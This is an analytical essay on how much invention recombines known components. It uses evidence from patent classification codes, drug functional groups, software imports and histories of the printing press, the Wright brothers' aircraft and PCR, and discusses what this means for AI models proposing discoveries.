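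How finely one divides technology makes a much bigger difference. Hartog and colleagues counted new combinations using the full set of detailed codes, and again using only the 474 broad classes. Roughly 45 to 80 per cent of patents had a new combination of detailed codes, depending on the period, but only about 4 to 10 per cent had a new combination of broad classes. Most patents therefore look like recombinations under the detailed codes and like refinements under the broad classes. This is the problem of grain again, and using the official codes doesn't solve it, because they vary widely in how specific they are. As Kim and colleagues point out, the class for active solid-state devices has 16 levels, down to labels such as "Floating gate dielectric layer used for peripheral FET" (a layer inside one kind of transistor), while the class for wire fabrics has only two, ending at labels such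 as "Chain".

The difference between recombination and refinement may not matter much for the argument about AI, because both use only known components. The patent evidence most strongly supports the claim that few patented inventions need a new component, and gives much weaker support to any particular estimate of what share are recombinations.

### How far apart the components are

A combination can be new without being very surprising. Kim and colleagues measured how surprising a pairing is by comparing how often two codes occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose code A is on 20 of 41 patents and code B is on 16. By chance, they would appear together on about 20 × 16/41 = 7.8 patents. If they appear together only once, that is more than four standard deviations below the chance level, so the pairing is very unusual.

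By this measure, new combinations mostly consist of conventional pairs, sometimes with an unusual pair added. The gap between the typical pair in a new combination and its most unusual pair has widened over time. The method works only with the broader categories, because most detailed codes are so rare that appearing together even once is more than expected by chance, which makes almost every pair look conventional.

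Youn and colleagues used a simpler measure of distance. They call a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class and broad if they come from more than one. Among patents with several codes, about 44 per cent were narrow over the whole period. The narrow share was about half before 1930, fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, and has risen back to about half since 1970. A combination counts as broad even if most of its codes come from one class. The patent on recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class.

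### The surge between 1920 and 1950

The fall in narrow combinations came during a period of unusual novelty. Hartog and colleagues digitised half a million pages of patent yearbooks and found that the share of patents with new combinations fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose rapidly between 1920 and 1950. The share rose in all six broad sectors they studied, most strongly in newer fields such as communications, electronics and chemistry.

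They connect the surge to the industrial research laboratory, which German chemical firms had pioneered and many American firms adopted after the First World War. Inventors in these laboratories, especially those working in teams, were more likely than others to combine broad classes that nobody had combined before. Engineers also took over much of the inventing. In the 1940s, they made up 0.7 per cent of the American labour force but about a quarter of inventors.

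If Hartog and colleagues are right, many of these combinations were possible earlier but weren't made until someone brought together people who knew the different parts. That would strengthen the case for AI models, which hold knowledge from many fields at once. But the evidence is the timing and the higher rates of novelty in laboratories. Firms that could afford a laboratory may also have chosen more novel projects, and laboratories had equipment for testing ideas, which a model doesn't gain from having more knowledge.

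Youn and colleagues found that the share of patents with new combinations was constant for almost 200 years, even though it surged during that time. The main reason is probably that they fitted a straight line to running totals, which respond slowly to change. If 50 per cent of the first million patents have new combinations and 70 per cent of the second million do, the running share rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. So 60 per cent is a reasonable long-run average, but the share differed between decades.

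Part of the surge may also be mechanical, because patents came to have more codes and a longer list is less likely to match an earlier one exactly. But this can't explain why, from the 1950s, the share of patents with new combinations of broad classes began to fall while the share with new combinations of detailed codes kept rising until at least the 1980s.

Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, also found that patents had made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. He explains this with a model from *Combinatorial Innovation and Research Strategies* (2015), in which researchers learn from past successes which components work well together. Once they use up the combinations that look most promising, their productivity falls unless someone finds new components or learns more about how the old ones fit together. In data on all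 US utility patents from 1836 to 2012, the model improved forecasts of how many patents each technology class would receive.

Clancy's later estimates fit this account of fields being "fished out". He calculated how many further patent applications each patent led to, and found that the number had trended downwards since the 1940s. That decline is a reason to be less reassured by the 13 billion possible pairs.

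### Codes assigned in hindsight

All these counts use codes that officials kept revising. In *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, Lafond and Kim (2017) used old manuals and lists to count the main classes that existed at different dates. The number grew fairly steadily, by about two and a half classes a year. They then dated each of today's classes by its first patent. Counted this way, most classes appeared in the nineteenth century and new ones became rarer afterwards, a slowdown that doesn't appear in the counts from the old manuals and lists.

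The US patent office created a class for artificial intelligence in 1998, for example, but the oldest patent now in it is from 1963. That patent describes an "adaptive neuron", and officials originally classified it under electrical communications. The class for nanotechnology dates from 2004, and studies have dated its first patent to 1986, 1978 and 1975. Lafond and Kim attribute these differences to reclassification.

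The main defence of the method is that hindsight can make the codes more accurate. If the device of 1963 really was an early artificial neuron, the new code dates that component's first appearance more accurately than officials could have at the time. Youn and colleagues value the codes because they apply the same definitions to two centuries of patents. Lafond and Kim agree that today's codes are often the best available, and they don't expect the changes to strongly affect results.

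However, Lafond and Kim's own simulation suggests that the slowdown could be an artefact. In it, new patents join existing classes, and occasionally a class splits in two, with its patents divided at random. Both halves usually inherit some old patents, so both look old even though neither existed before the split. This simple process roughly reproduced both the steady growth in the historical count and the slowdown in the count made with hindsight. But real officials split classes by subject, so a class for something truly new should contain few old patents, and the simulation doesn't establish that the slowdown is an artefact. Lafond and Kim also looked only at main classes, and the detailed codes may have behaved differently.

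The bias makes nineteenth-century patents look more original than they were and recent patents look less original. It doesn't affect the 2 per cent limit on originations, because a code that moves to an earlier patent still has only one first appearance. But it does affect which components count as known. A patent from 1980 that now has a code for artificial intelligence counts as using an established component, even though officials in 1980 had no such category. A model trained on the patent record of 1980 would have had the documents without the category that later connected them.

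The start of the record also exaggerates originality because, as Youn and colleagues acknowledge, inventors in the first decades of the nineteenth century rushed to patent technologies that already existed. Hartog and colleagues estimated the age of each class from when its patents accumulated. The classes they date to 1836, the earliest year, include apparel, bearings and wood turning, all of which are older than that. Some of the later slowdown in new codes must therefore come from inventors using up this backlog of unpatented technologies.

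The codes probably miss some originations among recent patents. Peter Persoon, in the Oxford Martin School's *Can reorganising old ideas help us invent faster?* (2026), points out that recent patents have had less time to be assigned to all the categories they may eventually belong to, which can create an apparent decline. Lafond and Kim found that the office created almost no new classes for the latest two million patents in their data. This might be because radical inventions had become rarer, but the office was also about to abandon the classification scheme and had little reason to keep improving it.

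A new component without its own code may at first look like a new combination of old ones. The European Patent Office recommends searching for codes that occur together to spot technological trends that don't have a category yet. Some recombinations in recent patents could therefore be originations that officials haven't recognised.

### New principles, unpatented science and value

In the nineteenth century, patent officials classified inventions by the trade that used them, so a device for cooling beer and one for cooling milk went into different categories. Since about 1900 they have mostly classified them by function. Both coolers now belong under "Heat exchange", and the subclass for dispensing liquids contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser.

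This lets researchers recognise the same component in different industries. But a refrigerator built around a newly discovered physical effect could end up in the same class as older refrigerators. The codes would then make an origination look like a recombination or a refinement.

The problem isn't universal, because officials sometimes classify by structure or material instead. Code 505/160, for instance, covers superconductors at temperatures where nobody had observed superconductivity before the 1980s. There are also errors in the opposite direction, because splitting a category can produce new codes without any new component. Officials broke up the old class for carbon compounds, for example, partly because it had become too large to search. On balance, classifying by function probably makes originations look rarer than they are, but nobody has measured by how much.

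*The double-edged sword of recombination* describes a method that uses the text of patents instead of their codes. It sorts patents into topics by their wording and identifies those that started a new topic. These patents were associated with local search, meaning work within one field, more often than theories of recombination would predict. A new topic isn't necessarily a new component, but the result suggests that counting combinations of codes may miss novelty that comes from working deeply in one field.

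A larger gap is that much of science never appears in the patent record. A patent has to cover something useful, so a physicist who discovers a new particle or effect usually has nothing to patent. When an engineer later patents a device that uses the effect, the effect is already a known component, so the device may count as a recombination. Patent data therefore understate how much of discovery as a whole is origination.

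Youn and colleagues set out to study invention, not science, so their 60 per cent figure can't support a claim about discoveries in general. *Identifying Ex Ante Characteristics of Radical Inventions Through Patent-Based Indicators* (2013) partly addresses this by scoring the novelty of a patent's combination separately from the novelty of its origins, and by distinguishing scientific origins from technological ones. This can help find patents that draw on new science, but not science that nobody patents.

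The counts don't measure how much each patent is worth, and Youn and colleagues write that their research is "silent on the quality of invention". Originations, the patents that introduce a code, could therefore hold far more than 2 per cent of the total value, or less if many of them are worthless.

Hartog and colleagues provide some evidence that new combinations matter. They compared their results with a list of breakthrough patents, whose wording resembles that of later patents but not earlier ones. The breakthroughs were 84 per cent more likely than other patents to have a new combination of broad classes, and 66 per cent more likely to have a new combination of detailed codes. But this comparison doesn't distinguish recombinations from originations, because a patent with a new code also has a new combination.

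Lafond and Kim found that patents officials had moved to a different main class received 24 forward citations on average, compared with 10 for patents that had not moved. Much of that gap reflects age, since older patents have had more time both to collect citations and to change class. But moved patents still tended to have more citations than others from the same year and original class. Officials may reorganise busy fields more often. Important inventions may also be harder to classify when they first appear, which would make the codes least reliable for the most important patents.

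## Drug molecules and software, where components can be counted

Researchers can identify the components of drugs and software from the product itself, without relying on patent codes. A molecule's structure shows which clusters of atoms it contains, and a program's code lists the ready-made software it uses. A computer can extract both by a fixed rule, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone later classified the product. Researchers still have to choose which unit to count, and for drugs this choice greatly affects the results.

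### Functional groups in allergy drugs

A functional group is a small cluster of atoms that largely determines how a molecule reacts and what it does in the body. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two attached to a ring of six carbon atoms. One is a hydroxyl group (oxygen bonded to hydrogen), and the other is an amide group (which contains carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen). The ring mainly holds the two groups in position. Chemists often try to improve a drug by keeping a frame like this and swapping the groups attached to it.

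Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, used an algorithm to find the functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that firms patented between 1990 and 2010. The drugs contained 1,044 different groups, and a typical drug had about five. Most of the drugs never reached the market.

Teng illustrates his categories with a hypothetical case in which only two earlier drugs exist, made by different firms. Diphenhydramine, sold as Benadryl, contains an amine group and an ether group. Fexofenadine, sold as Allegra, contains a carboxyl group. If Benadryl's maker then patents a new drug, that drug is a recombination if it has all three groups, a refinement if it has Benadryl's two groups on a different carbon frame, and an origination if it has a group that neither earlier drug had.

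Of the new drugs in the data, 79 per cent were recombinations, 13 per cent introduced a new group and 8 per cent were refinements. From 1990 to 2010, the share that introduced a new group fell from 20 to 8 per cent, while the share of recombinations rose from 68 to 82 per cent.

The 79 per cent share for recombinations includes combinations that were new only to the firm. If a combination has to be new to the whole market, that share falls to 65 per cent and the share of refinements rises to 22 per cent. The share of originations stays at 13 per cent, far above the less than 2 per cent found in the patent codes.

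But "new" here means new to allergy drugs. A group that heart drugs had used for decades would still count as new when it first appeared in an antihistamine. The database also has limited coverage before 1985, so some groups probably look new only because the earlier drugs that used them are missing. Both problems make 13 per cent too high as an estimate of the share of drugs that introduced a group no drug had used before. The gaps in the early records may also explain part of the decline after 1990.

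Even the firm with the broadest experience had used only about a third of the groups in the market. Firms that had used more groups later patented more drugs, even after Teng allowed for how many drugs they had patented before. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a model can learn about every group on record. But a firm that has put a group into its own drugs has also worked with it in the laboratory, and Teng's comparison can't separate the effect of this experience from the effect of knowing about the group.

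### What drugs with new groups were worth

Teng estimated each drug's value from the stock market's response to its patents and from the patents' forward citations. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new groups were worth the most. He found no clear differences between the categories among drugs that never entered trials. The table's percentages for value and citations cover only drugs that entered trials, and they show how far each category exceeded refinements.

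| Type of drug | Share of all new drugs | Market value of patents | Forward citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a new group | 13% | +183% | +290% |
| Recombination that uses another firm's group | 44% | +95% | +197% |
| Recombination of the firm's own groups | 35% | +73% | +123% |
| Refinement | 8% | – | – |

These estimates are imprecise. The gap in market value between drugs with new groups and recombinations that use another firm's group is about as large as the standard error of the first estimate alone, so it could be due to chance.

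If the drugs in trials had the same mix of types as all new drugs, those with new groups would account for about 19 per cent of the total market value and recombinations for about 77 per cent. Recombinations would then make up most of the value as well as most of the drugs. But this calculation uses averages, so it doesn't show which category the few most valuable drugs belong to.

### An economy without recombination

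Teng also built a model of the industry to estimate how much growth depends on recombination. In the model, a firm can look for groups it has never used or combine the ones it has. For a firm with i groups, producing new combinations at a rate λ costs an amount proportional to λ²/i^1.45, while finding new groups at the same rate costs an amount proportional to λ²/i^0.55. Doubling the number of groups cuts the cost of recombination by 63 per cent but the cost of finding new groups by only 32 per cent, so firms turn towards recombination as they gain experience. Each new product replaces an existing one, and growth depends on how often this happens.

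A group that is new to one firm may already be familiar to another. The chance that it is new to everyone is (1 + I)^−6, where I measures the stock of groups that anyone has found. The chance is 29 per cent at the starting value of I, 0.23, and falls to 9 per cent when I reaches 0.5 and to below 2 per cent when I reaches 1. Teng chose these numbers to fit the decline in new groups between 1990 and 2010.

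When he makes recombination impossible, the rate at which new products replace old ones falls immediately from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent a year and then declines to zero. In a simpler version of the model, where firms can no longer recombine their own groups but can still adopt groups from other firms, growth falls by 30 per cent.

The immediate fall of about 80 per cent follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since roughly 80 per cent of new products in it are recombinations and every new product adds the same amount to growth. In the model, drugs with new groups are worth more because a firm can make further drugs from those groups. If drugs with new groups are also better medicines in themselves, growth depends less on recombination than the model implies.

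The later decline to zero follows from the formula that makes new groups ever rarer. Teng fitted it to about 20 years of data on one kind of drug and then ran the model for 200 years. The formula does not account for the possibility that a new laboratory technique could suddenly make many new groups available.

If firms can recombine groups, growth in Teng's model continues at a somewhat lower rate even after new groups have almost disappeared. In Jones's model of recipes, progress stops when the number of ingredients stops growing. The results differ because Teng assumes that combining groups doesn't become more expensive as firms use up the good combinations, and that each success improves a product by the same percentage however many came before it. The drug data don't establish either assumption, so Teng's model is poor evidence that recombination could sustain growth by itself.

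### Similar molecules and new rings

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how similar each new drug candidate was to earlier ones. Their score divides the number of chemical fragments that two molecules share by the number of distinct fragments found in either. Two molecules with ten fragments each, eight of them shared, have 12 distinct fragments between them and score 8/12, or 0.67. A candidate is novel if it scores low even against the most similar earlier one.

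Among the early statins, which treat heart disease, Mevacor scored only 0.25 against its closest predecessor. Pravachol scored 0.61 against Mevacor, and Zocor 0.82. Over 15 per cent of all new candidates scored above 0.8.

Novelty was risky but valuable. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty was associated with a 24 per cent lower chance of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), patents worth about 10 per cent more, and 8 to 18 per cent more citations. This fits Teng's finding that new groups carry a premium but doesn't confirm it, because a low similarity score can mean either that a molecule contains something new or that it combines old fragments in an unusual way.

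Krieger and colleagues also give evidence that many drugs resemble earlier ones partly because firms avoid risk, so a shortage of new things to find may not be the only reason novelty is rare. When an expansion of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, improved some firms' finances, those firms developed more novel drugs but not more close copies. The share of recombinations in the record therefore partly reflects what firms were willing to fund.

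Teng's count ignores a molecule's carbon frame, and studies that examine the frame get very different results. *Rings in Clinical Trials and Drugs* describes an analysis of drugs approved over 80 years. The analysis counted a drug as a pioneer if both its scaffold (the rings and the links between them) and its overall shape were new, and the share of pioneers rose over time. Buntz (2021), in *Here's what molecular shape can tell you about pharma innovation*, reports that about 65 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2020 were structurally novel.

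These figures cover approved drugs of all kinds and a later period, so they don't contradict Teng's 13 per cent. The choice of unit probably explains much of the gap. A scaffold can be new because it joins two old rings in a new way, so a drug that introduces a new scaffold may still be a recombination of old rings.

Even a new ring may differ only slightly from a known one. According to *Enriching Chemical Space of Bioactive Scaffolds by New Ring Systems*, changing at most two atoms in known rings should produce about half of the new ring systems that enter clinical trials. A computer could list all such changes, so needing a new component is not always a serious obstacle for a trained model.

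### Libraries of code

Programmers usually import libraries, which are packages of code that somebody else has written for a particular job, such as drawing graphs. Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, collected the import lines from about 15 years of posts in 12 programming languages on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions.

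They give an example with three posts. The first imports the libraries "os" and "sys", the second "random" and "sys", and the third "os" and "random". If nobody has used any of these libraries before, the first post introduces two new libraries, the second introduces one and the third introduces none, but each post introduces a new pair.

The real data looked similar. In all 12 languages, new libraries became rarer per post over time, while new pairs kept appearing at a nearly constant rate. Imports were concentrated in a few libraries. In Python, the most common 0.4 per cent, or about 17 libraries, accounted for half of all imports.

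Mészáros and Wachs conclude that mature software develops mainly by recombination, but the steady rate of new pairs is weaker evidence for this than it looks. PyCon DE's *From Imports to Innovation* (2026), a conference talk, describes a model in which programmers mostly reuse popular components and occasionally add a new one. These two habits alone would produce a predictable rate of new combinations, whether or not the combinations were any good. Some new pairs on Stack Overflow may also come from beginners' broken code. Beginners were about three times as likely as experienced users to post a new pair, and the pattern held when Mészáros and Wachs limited the analysis to widely used libraries.

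Fang, Herbsleb and Vasilescu (2024), in *Novelty Begets Long-Term Popularity, But Curbs Participation*, tested whether whole Python projects with unusual combinations of components did better. They found a small effect on stars, the marks of approval that users give on the code-sharing site GitHub. Being in the most unusual quarter of projects rather than the most conventional quarter was associated with about 3.3 more stars, while the average project had 123. They found no clear link with downloads, and developers were slightly more likely to abandon the unusual projects.

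*The Strength of Weak Ties Between Open-Source Developers* (2024) examines where such combinations come from. Across more than 37,000 Python projects, light contact with other people's projects, such as giving them a star, predicted later innovation better than writing code for them did. If light contact causes innovation, AI models have an advantage, because they were trained on a vast number of projects. But curious developers may both browse more and innovate more.

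Import lines also omit the code programmers write themselves. A program that uses only old libraries may contain a new algorithm, but it would still be counted as a recombination or a refinement. The opposite error is also possible. People build new libraries largely out of older ones, so a new library may itself be a recombination.

### Biological targets

More importantly, a drug's structure does not show what its inventors had to know about biology. Most drugs act on a biological target, such as an enzyme or a receptor. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that the body uses to make cholesterol. Even if a statin contained only familiar functional groups, its inventors would still have needed to know about that enzyme. Teng's data include how each drug works, but he categorizes drugs only by their functional groups.

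The omission could also affect his estimates of value. Krieger and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in structural novelty raised a drug's chance of being the first to act on its broad class of target by over 40 per cent. If drugs with new groups also tend to have new targets, some of their extra value may come from the targets.

The argument about AI depends partly on when a drug's target was discovered. If the target was in the published literature before chemists began work on the drug, a model trained on that literature could in principle have proposed the combination. If the firm discovered the target while developing the drug, the model would have lacked one of the components, even if its training data covered all the drug's functional groups. Teng's 79 per cent includes both kinds of drug, and separating them would require the date each target was first reported.

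Allergy drugs are also a favourable case for counting recombinations. Teng chose them partly because their molecules are simple, and his method doesn't work for biologics such as vaccines and antibodies, which are much larger. Software may be even more favourable, since programmers can run a new combination as soon as they write it. A drug, by contrast, takes about ten years to get from discovery to approval, and only about one candidate in ten is approved.

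## Historical inventions taken apart into their components

Counting codes, functional groups or libraries can show what went into a product, but not what its inventors had to find out to make the parts work together. Taking single inventions apart helps to show this. The printing press, the Wright brothers' aircraft and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, all look like recombinations. For each, one can list and date the components, and look for what the inventors still had to learn by trial or measurement. One can then ask whether someone who had read everything written before the invention could have proposed the combination, and whether they could have known it would work.

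### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz by the early 1450s, using mostly old components. Romans were already pressing grapes and olives with screw presses in the first century. Paper had reached Europe by the twelfth century, and by about 1400 Europeans were printing pictures on it from carved wooden blocks. Goldsmiths and coin makers cut designs into steel punches and struck them into softer metal. Painters mixed their pigments with linseed oil.

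Even movable type, separate letters that a printer can rearrange for each page, existed before Gutenberg. The Chinese scholar Shen Kuo described type made of baked clay in the eleventh century, and Korean printers were using metal type by 1377. There is no firm evidence that Gutenberg knew of either. His press was a recombination if we count components known anywhere in the world, but partly an original invention if we count only those known in Europe.

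Gutenberg still had a lot to learn. A page of his Bible took about 2,500 pieces of type, all of which had to be nearly the same height to print evenly. The metal had to melt easily, fill a small mould sharply and survive thousands of impressions. The watery ink that worked on wooden blocks doesn't spread well on metal, so he needed an oily one. No theory of the time could have given him the right alloy or ink. Court papers from Strasbourg suggest he was already working on a secret project with a press and lead in the late 1430s, more than a decade before the Bible.

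Before Gutenberg, someone who had read everything could have proposed printing with metal letters and a screw press. They would have had reason for optimism, because Shen Kuo reported that movable type was very fast for hundreds or thousands of copies. But they couldn't have known whether anyone could cast Latin letters evenly and cheaply enough. It's hard to say how much trial and error this took, since Gutenberg left no account of his experiments and historians still disagree about how he made his moulds.

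### The Wright brothers' aircraft

The Wrights left much better records. Their main components were all known before they began their experiments in 1900.

| Component | Known by |
|---|---|
| Fixed wings with a separate means of propulsion | 1799 (George Cayley) |
| Screw propeller | Early 1800s, on ships |
| Two wings, one above the other | 1866 (Francis Wenham) |
| Movable surfaces for sideways balance | 1868 (a patent by Matthew Boulton) |
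| Petrol engine | 1880s |
| Measurements of the lift of curved wings | 1889 (Otto Lilienthal) |

The Wright brothers balanced their aircraft by twisting its wings, apparently without knowing about Boulton's 1868 patent on ailerons. Someone who had read everything would have known about the patent.

Proposing the combination was easy, because others already had. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers mention that Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a powered machine before giving up and that the French government paid for another, which failed. Light engines were also becoming available. When he introduced Wilbur's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), the engineer Octave Chanute, who advised the brothers, said that the lightest steam engine of fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. The brothers wanted a petrol engine of no more than 25 pounds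 per horsepower. When no manufacturer offered a suitable one, they had their own running on a test block within six weeks.

The lift of the wings gave them far more trouble. They calculated it as

lift = k × V² × A × C

where V is the wind speed in miles per hour and A is the wing area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that faces a wind of one mile per hour. C compares the wing's lift with the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the wind. The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. With the accepted k of 0.005 and Lilienthal's C of 0.545 for a wing tilted at three degrees, a wind of 17 miles per hour should have lifted 243 pounds, just enough for the glider and its pilot. The actual lift was about a third of that.

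Wilbur traced much of the error to k. In a letter of 6 October, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), he noted that Samuel Langley, the US Weather Bureau and another experimenter had all found values about two-thirds as large as Smeaton's. According to NASA, published values ran from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the modern value is 0.00327. So the right number was already in print, along with several wrong ones. Chanute thought the high figure came from measurements in natural wind and the low one from still air, which gave him a reason to keep the high figure for outdoor flying. Wilbur saw no theoretical reason for such a difference. A careful reader might have preferred the recent measurements to Smeaton's, but could hardly have been sure they were right.

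Correcting k to 0.0033 still gives a calculated lift of 160 pounds, about twice what the glider produced, so the brothers also suspected Lilienthal's figures. They mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the wing's lift pulled against the force on the plate. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the wing at 5 degrees, but they balanced at 18.

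The brothers then built a wind tunnel. In it, a model wing and a flat plate again pulled against each other, now in the same stream of air. The angle at which the balance settled gave the wing's lift. Because the wind acted on both surfaces, they didn't need to know its speed or the value of k. NASA estimates they made between one and two hundred models. They tabulated results for nearly 50, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5.

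On 6 October Wilbur was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong. Ten days later, after the early wind tunnel results, he told Chanute that Lilienthal was much nearer the truth than the brothers had thought. The website First to Fly likewise describes the table as largely correct and Smeaton's coefficient as far off.

The Wright brothers had to learn to steer by flying. They expected that tilting one wing more steeply into the wind would raise it, as it had when they flew the glider like a kite. In free flight that wing sometimes sank, because the steeper angle also slowed it. A fixed vertical tail made the glider dangerous, and a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting wings solved the problem. They could not have read about this problem beforehand, because hardly anyone had flown long enough to notice it. Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent only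 about five hours in the air in five years.

The Wright brothers designed their propellers more by reasoning than by trial. Ships had used propellers for about a century, but the brothers could find only rules of thumb for designing them. They treated a propeller blade as a wing moving in a spiral, argued about it for months and then used their wind-tunnel tables to calculate its shape. Their first propellers converted 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's. Reasoning from existing knowledge was very productive here, but that knowledge included measurements the brothers had made themselves a year earlier.

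Someone who had read everything published by 1900 could therefore have proposed an aircraft with all the main parts of the Wrights' machine, but could not have known that it would fly under control. Mississippi State University's *The Design and Test Strategy of Invention* explains that testing whole aircraft was a slow way to find out, because the wings, the weather or the pilot might have caused a bad flight. The Wrights learned faster by testing the parts separately.

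### The polymerase chain reaction

PCR begins by heating DNA until its two strands separate. As the mixture cools, two short synthetic pieces of DNA, called primers, attach at either end of the stretch the researcher wants to copy. An enzyme called DNA polymerase extends each primer into a new strand. The process can then start again, according to Nobel Prize's *Kary B. Mullis*. If every cycle doubles the number of copies, 30 cycles turn one copy into 2^30, or about a billion.

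Kary Mullis had the idea for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA repeatedly, in 1983 at the Cetus Corporation, where he researched how to make short pieces of DNA, according to SIVB's *Kary Banks Mullis*. Arthur quotes his later remark that "Every step involved had been done already," and the dates support it. Biochemists had known about DNA polymerase since 1956 and about separating and rejoining strands with heat since about 1960, and chemists were making short pieces of DNA in the 1960s. In 1971, members of Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory published a description of how to copy DNA repeatedly with two primers, but they didn't develop the method.

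In 1983, then, someone who had read everything would have had little left to invent to arrive at PCR. It's less clear that the idea would have been much use in 1971, because a component can be known for years before it is cheap or common enough to use. In a passage reposted on *Dr. Joshua Lederberg (born 1925)*, Mullis apparently recalls telling the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that short pieces of DNA had once been hard to get and that hardly any DNA sequences had been available. Designing primers for a stretch of DNA requires knowing the sequence at both ends.

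It was harder to predict whether PCR would work well. If each cycle copies only 70 per cent of the strands, 30 cycles produce about 8 million copies instead of a billion. Primers can also attach in the wrong places among the three billion letters of human DNA, and PCR then copies the wrong stretches too. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), Mullis's colleagues tested whether PCR could pick out a single human gene, and Randall Saiki produced the data needed for the early papers.

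The first version also needed someone to add more polymerase in every cycle, because the enzyme came from an ordinary gut bacterium and didn't survive the heating. By 1976, other researchers had already published a way to purify a heat-stable polymerase from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze had found in a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park in the 1960s. The Cetus team adopted this enzyme only a few years after Mullis had his idea. It also let them copy DNA at higher temperatures, where primers attach to the wrong places less often.

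This part of the story supports the argument about AI, because a model with the whole scientific record up to 1983 could have suggested the enzyme immediately. The enzyme was already known to survive heat, though somebody would still have had to test how well it worked in PCR. But nobody could have found the enzyme by reading in 1960, because biologists discovered it later by studying what lived in hot springs.

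### Designers who carry solutions between industries

Histories like these rely on what inventors wrote down or remembered. For *Technology Brokering and Innovation in a Product Development Firm* (1997), Hargadon and Sutton instead watched people at work at IDEO, a design company that had helped develop over 3,000 products for clients in at least 40 industries. Each researcher spent six to eight hours a week there for more than a year. They also held 60 interviews and observed 24 brainstorming sessions, most of them on video.

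Hargadon and Sutton list 30 products in which IDEO's designers used a solution from outside the client's industry. A leak-proof nozzle for a water bottle came from a shampoo bottle, for example, and a fastener for a portable computer's screen came from bicycle spokes. They describe four steps behind such products. Designers get access to many industries, pick up solutions there, store them and later retrieve them for a new problem.

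Much of the storage was physical. Designers kept toys, hinges and old prototypes in their offices, and filled shared cabinets with interesting materials. For one kitchen appliance, they collected over 100 existing products to study. They retrieved ideas by analogy, often in brainstorming sessions with colleagues who knew different fields. In a session on cleaning carpets, they drew comparisons with tank treads, combine harvesters and squids.

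Borrowed solutions rarely fitted their new use straight away. The designers of a home cholesterol tester borrowed the mechanism that loads and ejects a compact disc, but they had to change both the mechanism and the medical parts around it. Another designer built a prototype of a sliding computer door based on a garage door, but the project didn't use it. A second team borrowed the idea and also rejected it, and a third project put it into production years later. A combination is therefore hard to judge in the abstract, because it can suit one product after failing to suit others.

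AI models' broad knowledge should help with access to existing knowledge, but it would help less where the useful knowledge comes from taking things apart. The Wrights also drew on this kind of hands-on knowledge when they used tyre cement to fix the sprockets that kept coming loose on their propeller shafts. They knew the cement from their bicycle business and had once used it to repair a stopwatch.

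The study is good evidence that people carry solutions between industries, but only weak evidence of how often they do. Hargadon and Sutton built their list by looking for products with borrowed features, so it can't be used to estimate what share of IDEO's 3,000 products were recombinations. They say that only tests on large, representative samples could establish how far their model applies elsewhere. In a later article, Hargadon reports that the most successful firms he had studied concentrated on recombining old ideas, but unsuccessful firms may have done this just as much.

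### Hindsight and missing failures

The three inventions are famous because they worked, so they don't show how often promising combinations succeed. Most failures go unpublished, and the history of the printing press would look the same whether one promising combination in ten works or one in ten thousand. The three also don't show how common recombination is, because none of them began with a newly observed phenomenon, as X-ray imaging did.

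As with the pitfall trap, the parts are much easier to list afterwards. With some patience, one could list them even for Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute. Dating the components rules out parts that nobody had yet, but the historian still knows which of the available parts to look up. The table for the Wrights leaves out wings set in a shallow V, which almost every prominent flying machine had used for balance, because the brothers rejected them for working badly in wind. Someone reading the record in 1900 would have come across V-shaped wings far more often than Boulton's patent, and nothing in the record would have identified either as part of the answer.

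Still, case studies can be better evidence than this suggests. Some of their sources date from before anyone knew the outcome. Wilbur Wright's letters of October 1901 include his mistaken certainty about Lilienthal's table, which an account written after the first flight might have left out. Many of the failures in aviation were also well documented. Maxim and others had wings, engines and propellers too, so having the main parts wasn't enough.

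Because these cases are all famous successes, we cannot use them to estimate what share of discoveries are recombinations. They are better evidence that known parts are not enough. Choosing famous successes should, if anything, make it look easier than it is to get from known parts to a working invention, yet even these inventors had to experiment. The amount of experimentation varied, however, and PCR needed far less than the aircraft did.

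The best way to avoid hindsight is to choose projects before anyone knows how they will end. Hargadon and Sutton did this on a small scale, each following one IDEO team as it designed a product. One team designed a vacuum cleaner, which went on sale after its maker had paused the project for about six months. The other team finished its designs for a personal appliance, but the client never made it because another company had bought the client and changed its strategy.

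## New instruments and newly observed phenomena as sources of components

The heat-stable enzyme that improved PCR was available only because biologists had studied the organisms living in a hot spring. Observations like this are central to Arthur's theory of technology, because he thinks every technology uses some natural effect.

Arthur distinguishes an effect from the idea of using it. For example, air pressure falls with height, and a pressure gauge can use this effect to measure altitude. A laser printer depends on two effects: lasers produce intense, narrow beams, and charged surfaces attract particles of opposite charge. New components can therefore come from combining existing technologies or from finding new effects. Effects also tend to be discovered in groups. As physicists came to understand electricity between 1800 and 1875, the telegraph, the generator and the telephone followed,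 and radio came later.

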